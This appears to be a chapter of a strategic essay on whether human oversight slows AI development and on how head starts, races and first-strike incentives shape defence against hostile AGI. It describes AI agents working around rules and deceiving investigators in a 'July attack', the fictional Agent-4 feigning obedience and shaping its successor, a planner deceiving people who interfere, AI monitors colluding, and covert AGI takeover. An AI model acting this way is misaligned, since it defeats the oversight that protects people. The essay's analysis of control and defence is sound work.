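A reviewer of Drexler's report tried to estimate how much oversight would slow down an ordinary project, curing cancer. Under Drexler's proposal, people would divide the research into smaller jobs, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare, rather than simply telling an AI to cure cancer and waiting for the result. This should rule out "cures" that patients might not want, such as freezing their bodies. The reviewer guessed that the checks would delay a cure by anything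 from hours to months and thought most people would accept this, but still found the example unsettling. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a three-month delay to a complete cure would mean about 2.5 million more deaths, and somebody would certainly propose skipping the checks.

A commenter suggested that the incentive to remove human oversight is already strong in share trading, where programs trade much faster than anyone can supervise. When American share prices briefly collapsed in the "flash crash" of May 2010, regulators counted unsupervised high-speed trading among the causes. Others credited the same programs with much of the quick recovery.

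### Ten hours of review

A hypothetical research job takes 100 hours, of which 90 are work that AI can speed up and 10 are human review. If AI does its share 50 times as fast, the job takes 11.8 hours with review and 1.8 hours without it.

| How many times faster AI does its share | Hours with review | Hours without review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 11.8 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
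| 500 | 10.2 | 0.2 | 57 |

The delay is ten hours in every row, but it takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

The ratio matters most when each job helps with the next. If every finished job makes the AI 1 per cent better, and AI works 50 times as fast as people, then in 1,000 hours a supervised project finishes about 85 jobs and its AI becomes about 2.3 times as good, while an unsupervised project finishes about 556 jobs and its AI becomes about 250 times as good. Real progress would not be so smooth, but a modest delay in each cycle can compound into a very large gap.

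AI can't speed up some other steps either. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu uses Amdahl's law to argue that an intelligence explosion is still far off, because training a large model takes months and building data centres takes years. If the job above also includes 40 hours of waiting for a model to train or for cells to grow, it takes 51.8 hours with review and 41.8 without, so the unsupervised project is only about a quarter faster. People can also do some of the reviewing during the wait. Much of medicine involves waits like these. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes testing the ideas that AI agents produce as the new bottleneck in science. Oversight therefore slows work on a cancer cure proportionally less than it slows work done entirely in software, such as hacking.

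More reviewers would also help when the jobs are separate. Each job needs ten hours of review for every 1.8 hours of AI work, so six people could keep one fast system busy. They could not help much when each job depends on the one before it.

Skipping review can also lose time. If an unreviewed job has a 5 per cent chance of containing a mistake that takes 200 hours to repair, and review would catch it, then review saves ten hours of repair on average and is worth doing if it takes less time than that. A rogue AGI also makes mistakes, and it has a reason to check any successor it builds, because the successor might not share its goals. The difference in speed therefore depends on how often the unsupervised system would stop to check its own work.

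### Which human roles delay research

In his 2019 report, Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in AI research. They can participate by acting inside the research process, which may then have to wait for them. They can guide it by setting its objectives and judging its results. They can also monitor it by watching where information and resources go and what the new components can do, and intervene if something looks dangerous.

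People can oversee AI research without slowing it down, unless they take part in each step. A researcher who has to approve every experiment holds up the next one, but a manager can review last month's results and move computing power to a more promising project while the experiments continue. Drexler concludes that developers could automate basic AI research completely, run it at full speed and still keep the human roles that safety may require. People could still take part when they have something to contribute.

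He also relies on a distinction between basic research and applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods and tools, most of which are used for more research. They need not affect the outside world until somebody builds an application with them, so a monitor has time to examine a worrying new algorithm.

The July attack is a problem for that distinction because it began in a test, which is part of AI development, and not in a released application. Research stays separate from the outside world only if developers isolate it, and OpenAI took a week to learn that it had failed to do so.

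Monitoring is of little use if the monitor can't intervene in time. If a person needs six hours to notice a problem and intervene, a system working at 50 times human speed does 300 hours of work in the meantime, or nearly eight working weeks. If the system has to wait for the monitor's approval, though, monitoring becomes participation and causes the same delays.

An AI monitor could save some of the lost time by pausing the work and calling a person only when it finds something suspicious. If this happened in 5 per cent of the jobs above, and each alarm led to the full ten-hour review, the average job would take 2.3 hours instead of 11.8. Drexler similarly proposes that a system ask for advice when it expects people to be concerned about an action and is unsure whether they would approve. But a misaligned system might not ask, so a separate AI would have to raise the alarm, and saving time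 this way would be safe only if the two did not collude.

Drexler explicitly leaves applications out of this argument, because they affect people directly and many need extensive human involvement. This is a large omission for defence, because better algorithms protect nobody until someone uses them to repair a server, make a vaccine or shut down a dangerous laboratory.

Elsewhere in the report, Drexler argues that oversight adds value to applications. When a hospital's staff correct a proposed ventilation system, for example, they help design it. In medical research, the law already requires human approval for experiments on patients, and Drexler writes that oversight "is not optional (it is part of the task)". He suggests that AI could describe each proposal by its likely effects on people and direct reviewers' attention to the parts that matter. If this cut the ten hours of review to one,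 the job would take 2.8 hours. But the reviewers would then be judging the AI's description rather than the work itself, and in the investigation of the July attack, an AI analyst's summary obscured an agent's deception.

Drexler concludes that if safety doesn't have to slow development much, unsafe development is "best viewed as a bad-actor risk". This is reasonable as advice to responsible developers, who would have little excuse for recklessness, but it is less reassuring to defenders because they have to withstand the bad actors.

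### Permission in advance

In conflicts, Drexler distinguishes tactics from strategy. He accepts that people will hand tactical decisions to AI when speed matters, as they already do with missile defence and financial trading. Strategy is different because high-level plans usually cover long periods, and their quality matters more than how fast people choose them. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer people several excellent options. If time were short, a leader could quickly choose one.

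A slowly chosen strategy can still include fast action. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have revised over decades and which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterattack. Leaders could likewise approve a plan under which AI systems block an intruder within milliseconds. Drexler thinks events would rarely call for a completely new strategy at superhuman speed, especially if leaders had already taken superintelligent advice. He expects senior officials to keep their authority, because giving up more and more of it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

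This is a good answer to the claim that a human has to approve every shot. But in Drexler's example, a president still has to order the nuclear counterattack, so it is less automatic than a machine's response would be. Surprises are also probably more common when an intelligent enemy is trying to cause them. An attacker who learns what the defenders have permission to do will look for an attack that the permission does not cover.

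Leaders could prevent this by giving broader permission. Drexler suggests that an approved strategy could allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". The AI would then have to judge whether the circumstances were extraordinary. The only human decision might be one an official made years earlier, without knowing how the system would interpret it. If two rival countries both gave such permission, their systems could turn a false alarm into a war before anyone had read the first report.

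Giving an AI permission in advance works best for actions that people can undo. Isolating a suspect server for an hour might cost a hospital $10,000, while an intruder with another hour on that server might do $1 million of damage. The AI should then isolate the server whenever the chance of a real intrusion is more than 1 per cent, and staff can reconnect it later. An attacker might fake intrusions until the hospital had disconnected most of its own machines, so the permission needs a limit on how many servers the AI may isolate. A missile strike can't be undone, so people have good reason to keep that decision for themselves even if the delay is dangerous.

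Some companies also want to limit their own models' initiative. Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If a defensive job has 20 steps, and each has a 5 per cent chance of running into a rule that blocks it, such a model will finish only about 36 per cent of these jobs without asking for help. Many of the July agents worked around the rules instead. Few people would want a defensive model that does this, so some loss of speed is worth accepting. The loss will be smaller if someone with the authority to change the rule is on duty at all hours.

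### How much people slow AI development now

By September 2026, AI was responsible for 91.3 per cent of Google DeepMind's internal code changes, according to company figures reported by Huxiu. But only 11.9 per cent of requests to add changes to the shared code were "fully autonomous", meaning people had given the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people still had to set the direction, correct the AI several times or rewrite important parts themselves.

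The 88 per cent figure counts requests rather than hours, so it doesn't measure how much oversight slows the work. An engineer who spends five minutes typing three instructions counts the same as one who spends two days rewriting a module. The figure also covers every kind of human help, most of which is not a safety check.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different account in November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so he too was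 describing research that still involved people.

Anthropic seems to have gained more speed. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If that is right, human review was not yet a serious limit. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

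People were also still contributing ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of that technique's improvement, although the models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A laboratory that removed its researchers to save time would probably have progressed more slowly.

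In some jobs, people have kept a role that takes little time. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the AI-written code, and that agents and developers together finished one complex code migration six times as fast as was possible a year earlier. By Amdahl's law, the parts of that migration that did not get faster took at most a sixth of the time the whole job would have taken a year earlier.

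So far, the evidence mostly supports Drexler's view that human participation can contribute to the work. It is weaker evidence about AGI, which may stop benefiting from human help, as chess programs did. Once AI has better research ideas than people do, developers will keep people in the process mainly for safety, and competitors will notice that they could save time by leaving people out.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

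Defensive software work faces the same problem in practice. According to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), Google gave the model to trusted cyber defenders first, without its usual restrictions on hacking, and planned to release it to developers, businesses and consumers later. This spares the trusted defenders the refusals that held up Hugging Face in July. But someone has to decide who counts as trusted, and a small hospital or water company may have to wait.

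Writing a fix is only part of the work. Suppose a company used to need 30 days to find a flaw and write a fix, and another 14 days to test the fix and install it everywhere. If AI cuts the first part to a day, the total falls from 44 days to 15. Customers are protected only about three times as quickly, even though AI made the first part 30 times as fast. An attacker with equally good AI has two weeks to find the same flaw, or to study the fix and work out what it repairs.

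Companies could save most of those two weeks by letting AI install its own fixes at once, but they have good reasons to hesitate. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. An AI that installed thousands of fixes a day without testing could do more damage than many attackers.

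The delay is easiest to reduce where a machine can test reliably. If a proof checker confirms that a repaired program still meets its specification, a person need not read every line of the fix. People would still have to check the specification, but they could do that once, before any emergency, and use it for a thousand later repairs. Ten hours spent on the specification would then average 36 seconds per repair. This is probably the most useful form of Drexler's permission in advance, because people would approve a precise rule instead of a machine's judgement.

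### Why rivals cut their own oversight

A developer may think that review is worth the time and skip it anyway, for fear that a rival will skip it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

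Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care which team wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, a weak team can't catch a strong one by taking more risks, but when *μ* is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins.

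Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the level of safety from which no team can gain by changing its choice alone. If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which is the equilibrium unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case the equilibrium is *s* = 1.

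With *μ* = 1 and two teams that are complete enemies, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
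| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every race in the table, more enmity or more teams either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. Information increases the danger because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that took chances is then less likely to win.

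Faster AI probably makes the race worse in the same way as a smaller *μ*. In the 100-hour job, a team that skips review saves 10 per cent of its time if AI works at human speed and 98 per cent if AI is 500 times as fast. A careful team with somewhat better researchers could win in the first case but would have little chance in the second.

The model leaves out much of what Drexler hopes for. In it, only the winner's precautions matter, and no other AI can limit the damage if the winner's system turns out badly. Strong defences would make finishing second less frightening and a reckless winner less dangerous, so each team would have less reason to hurry. The model also leaves out inspections. Rivals who can verify each other's precautions might agree to keep them, although Armstrong and colleagues show that rivals should be careful about revealing how capable they are.

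A lot depends on who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and points out that everyone in it suffers equally. In the race described in *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster and skip precautions, but bear the risk themselves. That assumption fits a company whose faulty product ruins only the company, but a rogue AGI is a danger to everyone, including careful developers.

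*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals may race however large the catastrophe is. For example, a country that believes its rival will release an unsafe system whatever happens has little reason to wait, even if the disaster would be very large, because waiting would not protect it.

That belief may be mistaken. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that its supporters may overestimate the rewards, so even a purely self-interested country may be better off holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments are more convincing for a few governments that can watch each other than for dozens of companies and an unknown number of secret projects.

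By late 2026, heads of leading laboratories were asking for rules that would slow everyone at once. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a compulsory period of 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use a newly trained breakthrough model for research on its successors. If each generation depends on the one before, a 90-day pause would make a 120-day development cycle 75 per cent longer, but if AI had already cut the cycle to 30 days, the pause would make it four times as long. Laboratories that obeyed would stay roughly level with one another, which would relieve much of the pressure to skip safety work. However, a laboratory would gain more by secretly breaking the rule as AI research sped up, and a rogue AGI would not observe the pause.

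## What follows from who moves first

Good AGI can be strong, loyal and free to act, and still come too late. Somebody may build a hostile AGI first, or so soon after the good one that nobody has had time to use the good one for defence. Or the two may be about equally strong, and the hostile one may attack without warning. A long lead for the good AGI protects people against the first danger, but it helps little against a surprise attack unless they have used the lead to build defences that can survive one.

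### Whether anyone gets time to prepare

Wei Dai, who also questioned Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, doubted in 2019 that Drexler's period of unopposed preparation would ever come. He argued that services that can do any intellectual job can also help build an agent. As soon as they were good enough, somebody could combine a few of them into an agent or use them to design one, so hostile agents would appear at almost the same time as the tools for stopping them. Dai pointed out that Drexler argues only that superintelligent services *can* come before agents, which leaves open whether the gap would be ten years or ten days.

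Drexler thought few people would bother to build agents, because agents "offer no compelling value". Dai saw an obvious value in them, because many people would find it compelling enough if a quickly built agent could take over the world before the defences were ready.

Rohin Shah guessed Drexler would answer that a hastily built agent would not be much more capable than all the services around it, and so could not take over. Dai replied that, if so, ordinary police and armies equipped with services would be enough, and Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences against agents at such length. Dai could find only one explanation for the expected delay, which was Drexler's claim, made in two places, that agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs.

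Shah found this partly persuasive. The training methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over short, fixed periods, and nobody quite knew how to use them to produce very long-term planning. He imagined joining a "plan maker", which thinks for an hour and returns a plan, to a "plan executor", which carries out the next step. Both are bounded services, and together they could do almost anything, but he thought neither would have a reason to protect itself or gather power.

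Dai asked what would happen if somebody told the plan maker to cure cancer. The plan might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere. A person could read the plan and reject it, but a builder in a hurry would drop the requirement that people be able to read it. Shah conceded that he had put the point wrongly. He thought the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan instead of in the service, which seemed easier to deal with, though he couldn't say why. He agreed that the delay was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments for it were not strong enough to convince everyone. Dai then looked at the sections of the report that Shah recommended and found that most argue that agents won't come earlier than services, not that they will come later.

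Dai has been largely right about this. Companies now sell general agents, and Drexler himself accepted in 2023 that language models had made such agents easier to build than he had expected. Shah had described one way long-term planning might arise, through powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment where only long-term planners do well. Developers now train their agents on longer and longer tasks, which is a step in that direction. Defenders can therefore no longer count on the technical difficulty of building agents to give them a head start. They will have one only if careful people get strong AI well before careless or hostile people do.

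### Who is likely to be ahead

The reviewer Peter McCluskey found it plausible that responsible organisations would be well ahead, but called this one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. If powerful AI needs very expensive hardware, large and fairly cautious institutions will probably build it first. But Drexler also argues that existing supercomputers have about as much raw computing power as a human brain, which would let many more groups compete. McCluskey thought a poorly funded start-up or a lone hacker would be more tempted to risk building an agent. He hoped that human-level AI would need too many different components for a small group to assemble.

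Small groups still can't train a leading model, but they can download one that is some months old and turn it into an agent. So large companies have a head start over lone hackers, and its length depends largely on how soon somebody publishes or steals a comparable model.

The company in the lead may also have the dangerous system. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads AI development. Each generation of its AI is more capable than the last and harder to supervise. The fourth, Agent-4, appears to follow its instructions but is working against the company, and it begins to shape its own successor. Meanwhile, fewer and fewer people manage what has become a corporation of AIs.

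In that case the bad side has the head start. Other developers would have to contain Agent-4 with AI that is several months behind it, and OpenBrain's data centres, which would have run most of the defenders' workforce, would be running hostile copies of Agent-4. The company's staff could still cut the power if they found out in time. A race among responsible companies doesn't help much here, because winning it makes a company's AI stronger without making it more trustworthy.

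### Gradual progress can still produce a winner

Altman and LeCun expected many AI systems of similar strength to restrain each other, which seems most likely if progress is gradual. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even gradual progress might leave one project able to dominate the world. He accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance of one project gaining that ability at 30 per cent or more.

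Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had a chance of roughly 90 per cent or more of beating the entire world of 30 years earlier, which is the advantage of a chess player rated at least 400 Elo points above an opponent. His example was Germany in 1939 against everyone in 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and technology companies sometimes get that far ahead. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have collapsed in 1910 without the trade and supplies its army depended on, so a more advanced country's advantage depends heavily on its surroundings.

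Critics said that no project could get so far ahead unless it produced more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it only has to keep its own innovations secret while using everyone else's. Suppose nine projects each publish ten innovations a year, while a tenth makes eleven and keeps them secret. After three years the nine have access to 270 innovations and the tenth to 303, although the nine together produced about eight times as many as the tenth. Spies and leaks would narrow the gap, but he did not expect them to speed up as much as research would. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

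Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, the secretive project is 33 ideas ahead, but the others publish 90 a year and could match that number in 4.4 months. If everyone's research sped up tenfold, they could do it in less than two weeks. He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks.

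This correction makes it less likely that one rogue project will overpower everyone else, but it hurts defenders who count on a head start. Software repairs may speed up along with AI research, but building air filters and new factories probably won't speed up as much. If a lead shrinks from six months to three weeks, defenders lose most of the time they had to build them.

The danger of a single winner also remains. Kokotajlo writes in his review that if one company did 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. The company might gain control of a government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism with AI's help. Kokotajlo usually imagines that the company's own AIs have already taken control of the company by then.

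### How long a head start lasts

If careful developers are *L* months ahead and their precautions shrink that lead by a fraction *s* of a month each month, they will stay ahead for *L*/*s* months.

| Lead at the start | Months ahead if *s* = 0.1 | Months ahead if *s* = 0.25 | Months ahead if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 months | 60 | 24 | 12 |
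| 12 months | 120 | 48 | 24 |

If the defenders start six months ahead and give up a quarter of their speed for safety, they stay ahead for two years. But they are unopposed for only the first six months after they reach a dangerous level of AI, because a reckless rival six months behind will then reach it too. For the other 18 months, the defenders have the stronger AI but already face a dangerous opponent. Their lead then helps against attacks that stronger AI can stop, such as most hacking, but much less against a plague.

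The defenders also have to build protective equipment in that time. If the world has 1 per cent of what it needs, the stock has to double between six and seven times. Factories would have to double it every 27 days to finish in six months, or about every 3.6 months to finish in 24 months. Both rates are far beyond what industry can do now, although Drexler expects AI to design much faster factories.

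A fixed value of *s* is probably too optimistic, because human checks take up a larger share of the total time as AI speeds up. In the earlier example of a research job with ten hours of review, *s* would be 0.1 when AI works at human speed and about 0.85 when it is 50 times as fast. The six-month lead would then last only seven months.

Theft of the leading model's weights could end the lead suddenly. If a thief had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each month, the chance of keeping the weights safe would be about 74 per cent over six months and 29 per cent over two years.

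### The gaps in late 2026

The leads outsiders can see are short. O'Malley describes Chinese models, which include many of the best models anyone can download, as consistently only months behind American ones. Bengio spoke of a lag of about six months between competing models.

Nobody outside the laboratories can say how far ahead the unreleased models are, and METR's redacted study of Anthropic's faster progress doesn't settle the question. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but cited no decisive evidence.

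The length of a developer's lead depends heavily on whether its rivals have sped up too. If only Anthropic doubles its pace, a three-month lead grows to nine months in half a year, measured by how long its rivals would need to reach the point Anthropic has reached. If everyone doubles their pace, the three-month lead shrinks to six weeks. The longer lead helps good AGI keep bad AGI in check only if Anthropic's AI is safe and nobody steals it.

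In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, say that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. They also think that if somebody trains such an AI soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

All of them now expect such an AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it, roughly, as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several things changed their minds, most importantly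 METR's study, from which they calculate that AI has been progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Under their own model, that had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November 2026.

If they are right, defenders have about a year to do work that Drexler expected strong AI services to do over a much longer period, and they must do much of it with existing models.

A developer's lead can also be measured by comparing models' time horizons. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, a model *L* months ahead has a time horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as its rival's, or about 3.2 times for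 a six-month lead and 10 times for a year. If the leader's model has a time horizon of 27 hours, about the longest that Kinniment and colleagues found among public models, a rival six months behind has one of about eight and a half hours.

How much the lead matters depends on the task, so the leader is not 3.2 times as powerful. If breaking into a power company takes a skilled hacker 20 hours, the leader's model has a fair chance of succeeding and the rival's has a poor one, so the gap is decisive. The gap hardly matters if the job takes two hours, because both models will usually succeed. The rival may also be able to divide a long job into short ones, or make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it. And a model's time horizon doesn't show whether it has access to a laboratory, an army or a bank account.

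Equal ratios of task length don't even represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. An earlier version of the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the length of the rest.

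The doubling time seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so a six-month lead would mean a time horizon about 2.9 to 3.6 times as long. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were consistently fast or slow.

METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. This matters for defence because a reported software flaw is easy to check, while a judgement about whether a foreign government is preparing an attack is not.

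Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares them with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, METR-style estimates for September gave the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the difference may come from jobs that nobody could have completed. Anthropic, which has published less, may also be further ahead. If Naam is right, the AI Futures Project's dates are probably too early and defenders have longer to prepare. But attackers can choose the well-defined tasks on which AI does best, so the shorter horizons offer little protection against hacking.

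### When striking first wins

A long head start may still end with both sides having AGI of about equal strength. The reader of Drexler's talk who worried about oligarchy asked what would happen if AI services told all their users that whoever attacked first was certain to win. Equal strength would then deter nobody, though many people would expect it to, and the only solution might be for somebody to dominate the world to stop anyone else from doing so.

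Drexler's rough payoffs for two great powers show how much depends on that certainty. Each gets 95 from mutual defence, 100 from dominating the other and −100 from being dominated. If the side that strikes first wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses, striking is worth 200*p* − 100 on average. Waiting is worth 95 if the rival also waits, but an average of 100 − 200*p* if the rival strikes, so each side has to guess how likely the rival is to strike.

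| Chance that the first striker wins | Average payoff from striking | Striking pays if the rival's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | never |
| 75% | 50 | 31% |
| 90% | 80 | 9% |
| 95% | 90 | 3% |
| 100% | 100 | 0%: it always pays |

The two sides are equally strong in every row. If the first striker has an even chance of winning, neither side should attack. If the first striker wins nine times in ten, each side should attack as soon as it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the other will, and each knows that the other is making the same calculation.

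A secret advance, like the American hardware the same reader imagined, makes this worse, because its owner can attack with little fear of punishment. A false rumour could also start a war. A government that thinks a first strike has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival will launch one, should wait. If it hears that the rival has a secret chip and raises the second figure to 15 per cent, it should attack, whether or not the chip exists. Secrecy around unreleased models is therefore dangerous even when they are no better than the public ones.

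Nuclear powers reduced the advantage of striking first by putting missiles on submarines, where an enemy can't easily destroy them. Defenders could do something similar with AI by keeping spare computers and copies of their models in scattered, disconnected places. This would help most against a government, which has cities to lose if the defenders survive. A hidden AI might have nothing that the survivors could threaten.

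### The least scrupulous owner

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, thinks the first to strike will probably be the worst person who owns an AGI. He assumes that alignment succeeds, meaning that AGIs do what their owners tell them. He doubts that the first owner would use an AGI to stop everyone else from building one, which safety researchers call a pivotal act, though this is possible in theory. An early AGI would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and most owners would not dare to try. So more and more people would get AGIs that can improve themselves.

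Sooner or later one of them would tell an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, improve itself and take over. It could work underground or, if necessary, in space. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that an ever-growing number of players face only once. He notes that nuclear deterrence has lasted so far, but with only nine countries taking part.

One reader replied that almost everyone else would also have an AGI, that the attacker would have far fewer resources, and that attackers have less of an advantage outside biology. The reader added that defenders can grow exponentially too. Herd agreed that they could, but said they might not, because decent people would hesitate to cover the Earth or the Moon with military factories, so a ruthless owner would start first.

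A few months' hesitation could decide the outcome. Suppose the attacker has 1 per cent of the world's resources and doubles them every month while everyone else stays still. It will match everyone else combined in less than seven months. If the others notice after three months and then grow just as fast, the attacker will stay at about 7 per cent. The hope therefore depends on having some way to notice secret factories quickly, but not on defenders being as ruthless as the attacker.

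Another reader saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If a first strike can secure a lasting victory, it is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. If they are difficult, a ruthless attacker can't stop new AGIs from replacing its own. Herd replied that an attack might be possible but very bloody, in which case decent owners would put it off and a worse one would eventually carry it out. This saves his conclusion only if the attacker would accept destruction that left much less worth ruling.

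Other readers thought AGIs would warn their owners against starting such a war, or that everyone else would unite against an aggressor, so more owners would mean stronger deterrence. The second idea works only if the others can identify the attacker and survive long enough to respond. After the discussion, Herd thought people might survive, though not for ever, if a few governments controlled a handful of AGIs, but he had seen no workable plan for a larger number. His remaining hope was that the first owners would understand the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AI and use it to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Kokotajlo similarly hoped that a project that succeeded in aligning its AI might decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations stop unauthorised AGI projects.

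### Letting defenders go first

Defenders can also benefit from moving first, since a new model's developer decides who gets to use it first. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, had found one in the widely used database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google believed the attackers were about to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Mythos before any general release, and Google later gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted defenders first.

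Early access helps defenders in a way that a general lead in AI doesn't, because attackers who later get the same model will tend to find the same flaws that the defenders have already found with it. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in important software, and defenders repair 900 of them in the three months before the model is released. Attackers who use it in the same way can then expect to find about 100. They may still find others by using it differently, and an organisation that hasn't installed the repairs gains nothing.

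Three months may be enough to repair a web browser but not to replace the control systems of a power station, which may have to run for decades. Defenders with early access to a model that can design pathogens would still have to install air filters in the world's buildings. The developer also has to keep the model from being stolen and be right that it is safe to use. If the model is misaligned, as in *AI 2027*, the developer will have let it help build everyone's defences.

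The July attack exposed another limit. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI was still using only internally, so Hugging Face could not test its defences against that model beforehand. To prepare for such an attack, defenders would need access to a model during training, or at least before its developer runs large numbers of agents on it. Early access would slow the developer down and give more people a chance to steal the model.
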